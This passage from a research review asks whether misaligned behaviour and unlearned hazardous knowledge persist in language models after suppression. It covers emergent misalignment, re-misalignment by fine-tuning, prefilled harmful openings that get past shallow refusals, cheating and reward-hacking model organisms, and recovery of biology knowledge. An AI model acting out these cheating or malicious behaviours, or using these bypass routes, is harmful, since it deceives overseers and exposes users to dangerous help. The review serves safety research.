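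Huang and colleagues do not report controlling for response length either. In their safety test, the safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from an existing dataset, so the two probably differed in length and style. These differences could have affected how quickly the reversal worked. It is harder to see how they could have produced the rehearsal priming effect on their own, because that effect comes from comparing models that went through the same kinds of data and differed in how long the first exposure lasted. Any difference in length between good and bad answers would have been the same for all of these models.

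Answer length could still be part of what the models retained. Huang and colleagues matched the models on how often they showed the behaviour, but not on how long their answers were. A model with a longer first exposure might have kept more of that dataset's usual length and phrasing, which would help it learn from the same data again. The effect would then be real, but partly due to retained style rather than character. This objection applies less to the results on film reviews, since the positive and negative reviews came from the same website, but sentiment is a much simpler trait than malice. Repeating the misalignment test with answers of equal length would be a direct check.

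Both studies found that a realigned model could become misaligned again. Rao and colleagues found this when the lengths were similar, and only their run with mismatched lengths conflicted with Huang and colleagues' result. But they did not test whether the model became misaligned faster than the first time, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the head start. They also used only one base model and trained small sets of added weights, while Huang and colleagues trained all the weights.

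Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of the character in the weights. Turner and colleagues had earlier linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change of direction in the added weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a change in the first round of training on risky advice, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later rounds. This measure therefore cannot show whether a character has returned or is about to.

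### The pull towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji and colleagues proposed a different account of why alignment is fragile. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull a fine-tuned model back towards what it learned in pretraining. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, the pull is stronger in larger models and with more data.

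This would explain why Huang and colleagues could so easily reverse both safety training and misalignment. Each had moved the model away from its starting point, so the pull back toward that point would have helped to reverse it. But the pull does not favour malice itself. In the misalignment experiment, it would have helped the correct advice remove the malicious character and then hindered the second round of bad advice. It therefore gives no reason to expect the character to return faster after a longer first exposure.

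Huang and colleagues compared the two accounts more directly by checking whether a model that behaves as it did before fine-tuning also predicts text as it did before. At the point in the reversal where Gemma-2-2B's score matched the baseline, they measured the log-probability per token that it gave to the data from the first exposure. This measure is closely related to Ji and colleagues' measure of compression. The table shows averages over three runs, and values nearer zero mean better predictions. The "None" column is the base model.

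| Data from the first exposure | None | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The log-probability of the bad advice never returned to the base model's level. After 1,024 steps of training on bad advice and a reversal that brought the misalignment score back to normal, the model still gave each token of the bad advice about 20% more probability than the base model did. Huang and colleagues accept that this is compatible with a pull towards pretraining, but argue that this pull alone does not explain why models with the same score still differ according to their history.

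The gap between the base model and the others is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model had not gone through the reversal. Correct advice can teach a model wording and format that bad advice shares, and negative film reviews can teach it what positive ones look like. The results for reviews suggest that much of the gap comes from the reversal training. The log-probability of positive reviews rose by 0.108 between the base model and the model with 128 steps of first exposure, but by only another 0.019 between 128 and 1,024 steps. A model that had gone through only the reversal would have been a better baseline.

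The increase with longer exposure is better evidence of a residue, and it appeared in every run for safe answers and for both kinds of review. It was least regular for misaligned advice, the behaviour that most resembles a character. The average there fell between 128 and 256 steps and again between 512 and 1,024, and in one run the model with the longest exposure predicted the bad advice less well than the model with the shortest.

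The two accounts also apply to different training histories. Huang and colleagues' theory covers behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning, because its assumption of a stable kernel does not hold for pretraining. Ji and colleagues' account is more relevant to a malicious character that a model learned in pretraining and developers then suppressed. But that account predicts a return towards everything the base model learned, which includes helpful and harmless characters as well as malicious ones. Which character reappears would depend on how common each was in pretraining and on what the new data favours.

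## How durable suppression is under different training methods

The realignment experiments all trained the misaligned character out by fine-tuning on good answers. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two model organisms to compare this with other ways of suppressing a behaviour, then tried to bring the behaviour back after each one.

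The first model, called the narrow-trigger organism, cheats on multiple-choice exam questions when they contain a cue and answers normally when they don't. Most of the 2,000 questions in its training data came with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had stated the answer. In the sample answers, the reasoning mentions the cue partway through and ends with the wrong option. The model's exploit rate is the share of questions that it answers correctly without a cue but answers with the planted option when there is one. The original model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, already followed such cues fairly often, with an exploit rate of 26.1%. Training raised the rate to 70.3%.

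The broad-trigger organism is a case of emergent misalignment. To create it, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it eight ordinary questions 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

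After each behaviour was suppressed, the experiments tested two ways of reactivating it. One was further training on the data that had created the behaviour. The other was training on 6,000 mathematics and coding problems with worked solutions, which stood in for the harmless fine-tuning that a released model often undergoes.

### Shallow safety training

He and colleagues based their own suppression method on earlier research into refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. The two versions differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of an answer, and much less after that. Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety training of this kind shallow. Let x be a request, h a harmful answer, h₁ its first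 token and h₊ everything after it. Then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₊ | x, h₁)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. Training can bring the whole product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. In the extreme case the second factor stays at 1, and the model will complete the harmful answer if anything gets it past the first token.

A few opening words can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version normally refused almost everything, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls safety training in current models shallow, but it cites Qi, Panda and colleagues for this claim,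 and its own measurements concern a different kind of training.

To deepen the chat model's safety, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. This reduced the 42.1% rate of harmful answers to 2.8%. The effect was less durable against further training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary chat model after the same fine-tuning.

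He and colleagues hypothesise that the same idea applies to misaligned behaviour in general, so that suppression lasts longer if a model has been trained to recover from many partly misaligned answers. The analogy is inexact because refusals have stock openings, while a malicious character can begin an answer in many ways.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and recovery

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers from another source. To suppress cheating, He and colleagues used 1,000 questions that still contained a misleading cue, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. Broad misalignment has no cue to target, so they used 500 general questions, such as how to report discrimination, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

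Their reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward r. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. For broad misalignment, the reward was GPT-4o-mini's alignment score. The method has a weakness here, because a partly suppressed model rarely writes a bad answer from a normal prompt. Training then has few bad answers to correct and never reaches the situations in which the model has already started to misbehave.

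He and colleagues' new method, PEARL, creates those situations deliberately. Before suppression, they collect misaligned answers from the organism. During training, they cut these answers off at random points and have the model continue from there. For example, if the organism had begun to suggest expired medication to a bored user, the model would receive a high reward for steering the answer towards something harmless. Only the continuation counts towards the reward, and the model does not learn to reproduce the bad opening. PEARL mixes these starts with ordinary prompts and calculates the advantage separately for each starting point, so that the easy cases do not outweigh the hard ones.

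Prefix-SFT uses the same bad openings, but it trains the model to reproduce a fixed correction and a good answer instead of working out its own recovery. This separates the effect of the openings from that of learning to recover independently.

### Retraining on the bad data

The table shows the percentage of GPT-OSS-20B's answers that were misaligned after suppression and again after further training on insecure code, averaged over three runs. The 18,000 examples are the original 6,000 repeated three times. "Secure code" is the realignment method from OpenAI's study.

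| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| Secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 14.87 | 16.84 |
| SFT | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 | 5.12 | 8.86 | 12.54 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

SFT lowered misalignment from 29.5% to 3.83%, but by the end it had climbed back to half its original rate. GRPO lowered misalignment to nearly the same level, and it rose much less afterward, so a low score after suppression is a poor guide to how long the suppression will last. With PEARL, misalignment stayed below 2% throughout.

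GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the PEARL model during training and judged it afterward, so the model might only have learned to score well with that judge. He and colleagues checked this with three other judges, and none put the rate above 1.4%. On 48 questions not used in the training, the rate was 2.0% after 18,000 examples.

Reinforcement learning seems to matter more to PEARL's advantage than bad openings do. Prefix-SFT used bad openings too and ended at 12.54%, so they do not explain the advantage alone. Part of the gap between GRPO and PEARL also comes from PEARL having the model write up to three times as many answers per prompt. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of answers, GRPO ended at 1.50% and PEARL at 0.12%. Both models in that comparison skipped the short round of SFT that began the runs in the table. Without that round, ordinary GRPO with enough answers per prompt was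 about as durable as PEARL was in the main comparison.

SFT's weakness may also be specific to GPT-OSS-20B. When He et al. repeated the broad test on Qwen3-8B, misalignment levelled off at 13–14% in the original model, while a version of SFT kept misalignment near or below 2% even after 30,000 examples.

Cheating came back more easily. After training on 2,000 of the original cheating examples, GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 35.5% with SFT, 36.3% with GRPO and 21.8% with PEARL. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT was more durable than PEARL after the same number of examples. He et al. attribute this to SFT's training data, which directly targeted the cue.

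They also checked whether suppression had changed only the final answer. On 30 questions with cues, they looked for cases where the model answered correctly even though its reasoning had been leading to the planted option. The share of such cases was 33% in the organism and at most 7% after any suppression method. Suppression had therefore changed the reasoning as well, but the cheating still returned.

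### Return compared with first learning

The first row of the table appears to show the original GPT-OSS-20B being trained on insecure code for the first time, which lets us compare the return of misalignment with its first appearance. He and colleagues label the row only "Base" and do not discuss it, but its starting scores match those of the original model. The retraining procedure was the same for every row.

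Misalignment returned more slowly in the realigned models than it had first developed in the original model. The original model reached a misalignment rate of 13.31% after 2,000 examples, while the SFT model took between 12,000 and 18,000 examples to reach that rate. The model realigned with secure code was the least durable in the table and started from a higher rate than the original, but it stayed below the original at every later measurement.

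The SFT model became misaligned again more slowly than the original model became misaligned, which counts against the strong claim that a suppressed character always comes back faster than a model would first learn it. A residue of the first misalignment may still have sped up its return. But the SFT model had also seen 500 safe answers that the original had not, and these could have slowed the return by protecting it against any bad data. The experiment measures only the combined effect of residue and protection.

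Separating the residue from the protection that safety training adds would take a control model that received the same safety training without ever having been misaligned. If the SFT model then became misaligned sooner than this control, the difference would be residue. He et al. did not include such a model. The rehearsal priming effect rests on a better-matched comparison, because all of those models had been through the same kind of reversal. Both findings can be true if the residue is real but smaller than the protection.

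Another method they tested suggests what happens without that protection. It trains a model to recognise its own news summaries, which contain no lessons about safety. After this treatment, misalignment rose from 5.23% to 14.12% with 2,000 examples of insecure code and to 25.68% with 18,000, almost the same as in the original model. The treated model was no longer protected, but it didn't clearly become misaligned faster than the original either. However, it is a poor control because its answers were still about as badly aligned on average as the organism's before suppression.

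PEARL raises a problem for any definition of removal based on how much training it takes to bring a character back. Bringing the character back took far more training than teaching it to the original model, so PEARL removed the character by that definition. But removal alone would leave a model about as easy to misalign as one that had never been misaligned. The PEARL model was much harder to misalign, so it must have gained some new resistance, which could be hiding a remnant of the character. If a character takes a lot of training to bring back, that is evidence of durable suppression, whether or not the old structure is gone.

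The measurements also start too late to rule out a brief head start, which should be easiest to see in the first few hundred examples. He and colleagues report results at 500 examples for the three additional judges, and these conflict:

| Judge | Original model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 5.61 | 13.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.00 | 15.12 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 47.96 | 19.77 |

The suppressed model became misaligned much sooner according to the first judge, as the residue hypothesis predicts, but not according to the other two. The figures have no error bars, and the third judge's ratings are doubtful anyway, since it rated 13% of the original model's answers as misaligned before any retraining. From 2,000 examples onwards, nearly all the measurements by all three judges show the suppressed model as less misaligned.

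### Harmless data and weakened refusals

Training on mathematics and coding problems did not bring back broad misalignment. The rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88% in the SFT model and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points with the other methods. Cheating partly returned in GPT-OSS-20B, where the exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the SFT model, 6.6% to 12.4% in the GRPO model, and 2.0% to 4.1% in the PEARL model. In the SFT version of Qwen3-4B, the rate barely changed.

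The result for broad misalignment contrasts with an older finding about refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, including the Dolly dataset, which Hawkins and colleagues later used to study toxicity. Both models then complied with more harmful requests, though fewer than after training on harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost some of their safety training, or that becoming more helpful conflicts with refusing.

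The later study by Qi, Panda and colleagues gives a more specific explanation. A chat model usually begins a normal reply with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the replies in many datasets go straight to the answer. The first few training steps therefore make large corrections to the opening tokens, which is also where shallow safety training has its effect. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to about 25%, mostly in the first ten steps.

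In a similar run, the rate reached 23.4%, but only 3.8% when the training steps started small and grew gradually. The model that had practised recovering from harmful openings reached 2.1% even without this precaution. Gemma's chat version hardly changed (1.8% to 2.0%). Harmless fine-tuning thus often weakens refusals, but not always, and in Llama-2 the weakening looks more like damage to a fragile safeguard than the return of a character. Betley and colleagues showed with a jailbreak control that a model can comply with harmful requests without being malicious.

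The outcomes may differ because of what each model did before suppression. Perhaps harmless training removes some of the suppression and lets a model drift back towards its earlier behaviour. The base version of Llama-2 complied with most harmful requests, and the original GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading cues 26.1% of the time, so such a drift would bring both behaviours back. But the original GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers only 1.45% of the time, so drifting back would make it less malicious. The return of hazardous knowledge after training on harmless text would also fit this explanation, since the original models had that knowledge. To test this conjecture on cheating, He and colleagues would have had to give the original model the same mathematics and coding problems and see whether its exploit rate also changed.

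### Unlearning one habit of a character

A model can also begin to act like a character it has learned about but never displayed, which drift towards older habits does not explain. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented such characters in *Behavioral Couplings*. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. They wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, including encyclopedia entries and fiction, mixed them with general web text and trained a model to predict them. Afterwards the model showed neither behaviour. They then fine-tuned it only to explain science like a rubber duck, and it also began to discourage human friendships.

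The same pattern appeared with two other invented characters and in two models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. After a model was fine-tuned on one of a character's two behaviours, the other appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, but it never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. The effect also depended on which behaviour was trained. When Qwen3.5-9B was taught a similar but unrelated habit, such as explaining science like a classroom teacher, the character's second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers.

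This is close to Deeb and Roger's test for whether facts return, because the second behaviour is absent from the new data. The missing details can only have come from what the model had learned about the character earlier. However, the behaviour was appearing for the first time, having been latent since the model read the documents, and had never been trained out.

Hahm and colleagues next tested whether unlearning could keep the second behaviour from appearing. They applied NPO to the version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on the documents, using 1,000 examples of the second behaviour as the forget set. They then fine-tuned the model on the first behaviour, as before.

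| Character | Trained behaviour | Second behaviour after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls (98%) | Prefers acacia trees (0%) |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum research (99%) | Aims to conquer humanity (0%) |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck (100%) | Discourages friendships (0%) |

Without unlearning, the second behaviour appeared in 49% to 93% of this model's answers. After unlearning, it stayed at zero for all three characters. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model still learned the trained behaviour almost perfectly.

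The result shows that unlearned behaviour does not always return under related training, but the test was fairly mild. The second behaviour was already at 0% before unlearning, so NPO prevented it from emerging rather than removing it. Hahm and colleagues never retrained the model on the unlearned behaviour itself, which He and colleagues did with insecure code. They also did not check whether system prompts or changes to the model's internal activity could still bring it out, although both had worked before unlearning. The model may still know that Ducky discourages friendships and have learned only not to act that way.

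The characters were also new to the model, which may have made them easier to unlearn. In Łucki and colleagues' test, training on harmless text brought back much of the pretrained knowledge that NPO had suppressed, whereas the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger unlearned with a related method mostly stayed forgotten. A malicious character drawn from many stories in the pretraining data could therefore be much harder to unlearn than Ducky. Developers would also have to know which behaviour to target, so Hahm and colleagues describe their result as a proof of principle.

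## Models trained without the knowledge or the character

The clearest signs of residue so far came from comparisons with a model that had never learned the material, such as Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained image classifier. To build the same control for what a language model learns in pretraining, researchers have to filter the material out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is expensive, but two teams have done it with models of moderate size, one removing text on hazardous biology and the other text about AI.

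### Biology filtered out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for some of them to keep out the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

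O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP questions, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the forget set. The models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. They point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Good data may be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

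The experiment shows how slowly a model learns this material when it is new, which gives a baseline for judging whether unlearning left any of it behind. An unlearned model that recovers the material within a few hundred steps learns it far faster than that baseline.

The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. An unfiltered model treated with Circuit Breakers soon regained its hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Hu, Łucki and their colleagues lacked this control. The result supports their interpretation that harmless text revives what a model already knows, although the team tested only one kind of text and one family of models.

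Scores on this benchmark can still rise when a model lacks the facts being tested. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activity to try to produce correct answers, the multiple-choice scores rose, but the scores without visible options did not. They suspect that the change brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning the filtered models on deliberately false biology also often raised their scores.

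Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A filtered model lacks the facts but keeps the general ability to understand and apply them. Circuit Breakers prevented models from using the abstract, but no safeguard worked when the team combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

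### Learning from an unlearned model's outputs

A developer who has trained a model on unfiltered data cannot filter that data afterwards. The nearest substitute is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to test whether a model can behave exactly like one that never learned something and still keep traces of it.

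They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's predictions on both languages by minimising

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(y) · log[p_T(y) / p_S(y)]

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token y. The sum is zero when the two agree completely, and in training it came close to zero. As a control, they trained a student with random starting weights to match the same oracle.

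Both students now behaved as if they had never been trained on Korean. When the team fine-tuned them on Korean text, the student that had previously learned Korean relearned it quickly, while the one with random starting weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with models that had learned to multiply and divide. Since the two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference must come from their starting weights.

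This is a problem for any definition of unlearning that compares only behaviour, as Yoon and colleagues' definition may. Under such a definition, the student that had known Korean would count as a success.

#### Fresh and damaged copies

In practice, a developer has no oracle to copy. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore used existing methods, including RMU, to make models unlearn Korean or multiplication, then distilled each unlearned model (the teacher) into a network with random weights (the student). The student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Unlearning keeps the unwanted ability out of those outputs, so distillation does little to build the underlying structure in the student, though it remains in the teacher's weights. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

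How well the student resists retraining depends on how well unlearning worked on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and the resulting student was harder to retrain.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

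θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α at 0 the unlearned model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 nothing of it remains. More damage made the ability harder to relearn but took longer to repair. For Korean, discarding a fifth of the old weights' size already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed more than half. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of filtering and retraining for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering has to sort all of it.

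These models had about 100 million weights, and Korean made up half of one model's training data, whereas hazardous facts would be a small part of a much larger corpus. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran a more realistic test with WMDP and Gemma-2-2B. Distillation slowed relearning there too, but it lowered general knowledge on MMLU by 4.88% on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. The team thinks it trained the damaged model too little, on text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

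They did not try the method on a character, where it would face a further problem because distillation passes on whatever the teacher displays. An assistant that never behaves maliciously in its own voice may still write convincing villains when a user asks for a story, and a student that copies those stories would learn what a villain is like. Distillation might still break a hidden link between the villain and the assistant's own voice, but that would need a separate test.

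### Pretraining without misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in models' training data. Their models were the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered version started from one of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

The filtered version left out documents that contained general AI vocabulary or the names of AI companies or of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. It also left out documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". The filter removed 9.30% of the main pretraining data. Two other versions kept all the natural text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

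The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. After pretraining, every version got the same post-training, first on about two million conversations and then with DPO.

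The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt told the model that it was an AI. In the fourth row, the documents about bad AI appeared only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining.

| Pretraining data | Articles, before post-training | Articles, after | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
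| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

Removing text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often, and most of this reduction remained after post-training. The reduction shrank to about six percentage points when the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did.

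The model in the third row was trained on the most text about misaligned AI during the main stage of pretraining, yet after post-training it was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. A simple account of residue does not explain this. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When the bad examples came only at the end of pretraining, their effect was still visible after post-training, so timing seems to matter as well as quantity. The team has no clear explanation for these results.

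The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each question had two options and the researchers averaged over both orders, so a model that picked by position alone would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much two runs on the same data would differ. The safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned toxicity and requests for dangerous help, not deception or power-seeking. That the differences survived this training is therefore only weak evidence that they would survive post-training that targets those behaviours directly.

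#### Personality traits

The questions about AI dilemmas test a rather narrow part of a character, so Tice and colleagues also used TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about personality. One is a request for advice on destroying a business rival. Before post-training, the model trained on text about good AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the unfiltered model and the model trained on text about bad AI. The filtered model scored higher on these and other negative traits than the unfiltered one, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to chance. The models hardly differed on ordinary traits such as extraversion.

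Post-training removed most of the effect on personality. Psychopathy scores remained somewhat higher in the unfiltered model and the one trained on documents about bad AI, but the team considers this inconclusive. Pretraining data therefore had a lasting effect on how the models resolved AI dilemmas, and much less on their general personality. The synthetic documents described such dilemmas, so the models may have learned more about what AIs do in certain situations than about what kind of character an AI has.

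#### Whether later fine-tuning restored the differences

If post-training had only suppressed what the models learned in pretraining, further training might have brought their original misalignment back. The model with bad AI added throughout is the best test, because post-training had nearly halved its misalignment score on the article questions. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment scores they had at the end of post-training, regardless of their pretraining data. They found no sign of the pull towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues describe.

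Harmless training also failed to restore broad misalignment in an experiment by He and colleagues, but there the bad behaviour had come from fine-tuning. In Tice and colleagues' experiment it came from pretraining, as hazardous knowledge does, and it still did not return. But the test was mild. The programming examples came from the same collection as the post-training data, and the models had already practised the multiple-choice questions during post-training. This further training may therefore have reinforced post-training more than it disturbed it. Tice and colleagues report only misalignment scores for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the differences in personality came back.

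Fine-tuning on harmful data, whether bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, made all four main versions broadly misaligned. No version was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model said that men should hold most positions of power and that society should strictly enforce gender roles. Emergent misalignment evidently does not require stories about evil machines.

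But the filter had targeted machines and other non-human minds. It removed most AI villains from the training data, but the model could still learn about human tyrants, swindlers and bullies. The comparison also uses misalignment rates at the end of fine-tuning, so it could miss a difference in how quickly the models became misaligned.

Askin and colleagues came closer to the missing control by replacing natural language with an artificial world. Each task in it has two versions, one standing for aligned behaviour and the other for misaligned behaviour. They varied how much of the misaligned version was in a small model's pretraining data, then trained the model on the aligned version and finally on narrow misaligned data. For tasks that were harder to learn, the spread of misalignment to other subjects seemed to depend on the early exposure, as would be expected if narrow fine-tuning draws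 on something the model already has. Askin and colleagues consider the same experiment too expensive with real language models. An artificial task also lacks the richness of a character.

### Where a bad character comes from

Filtering out human villains too would require knowing which documents teach a model about them. The most direct evidence comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which ranks web documents by how strongly they activate the features behind misalignment.

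Some of the highest-ranking documents were obvious candidates for removal, such as fan pages about fictional villains and role-play about domination. Others were first-person accounts of abuse, reports of vigilantes who presented harm as self-defence, and political opinion posts. Features connected with sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject, and for some features no single topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents. Key terms can find most text about dangerous viruses, but irony and contempt have no distinctive vocabulary. A filter that caught all of this material would also remove victims' testimony and a lot of ordinary argument.

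The team then fine-tuned three models on documents of this kind to see whether they would become misaligned. It selected 1,000 documents for each model, wrote a user question to match each document, and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model on bad medical advice had produced a misalignment rate of 35%.

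Synthetic examples based on the same documents were more effective. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer based on each document, training on these examples brought misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Examples based on randomly chosen documents led to 3.96% misalignment under the same training. Part of the effect therefore came from the format or the style of machine-written text, but the villainous content seems to account for most of it. Examples based on one Gemma model's documents also misaligned the other.

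The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. On this view, a harmful answer in the assistant's own voice implies that the assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain only teaches the model about villains. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI were so effective, since those documents described how an AI behaves.

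If that is right, filtering would have limited value. It could reduce the number of villains a model reads about, but harmful fine-tuning needs only one suitable character to attach to the assistant, and ordinary text about people offers many. However, the experiment does not establish this. Fine-tuning an assistant to answer with web documents is very different from pretraining a model on them, and the poor result may just reflect broken output. The high-ranking documents are the ones that activate the features most, which does not prove that such documents created the features. Pretraining a model without these documents would test this directly, but the team could not afford to do it.

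The evidence from filtering toxic text is discouraging. O'Brien et al. discuss two studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien et al. also tested some of Maini et al.'s models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist harmful fine-tuning. Both earlier teams suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

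O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to dispositions but not to precise knowledge. A fact about a virus appears in a small number of documents, and a model that has not read them cannot easily work it out. Cruelty takes no special information, so a model trained on data with no villains could probably still play one from a short description, much as the models trained without hazardous biology could answer questions when given the abstract.

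## Where the comparison between knowledge and character holds and fails

The argument from knowledge to character starts from the finding that unlearned knowledge usually stays in the weights and returns after brief fine-tuning. For characters too, good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what is inside a model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. This model and a comparison model trained without the cheating both scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. However, the toxic persona feature was more active in the reward-hacking model, which Wang and colleagues treat as a possible early warning of wider misbehaviour.

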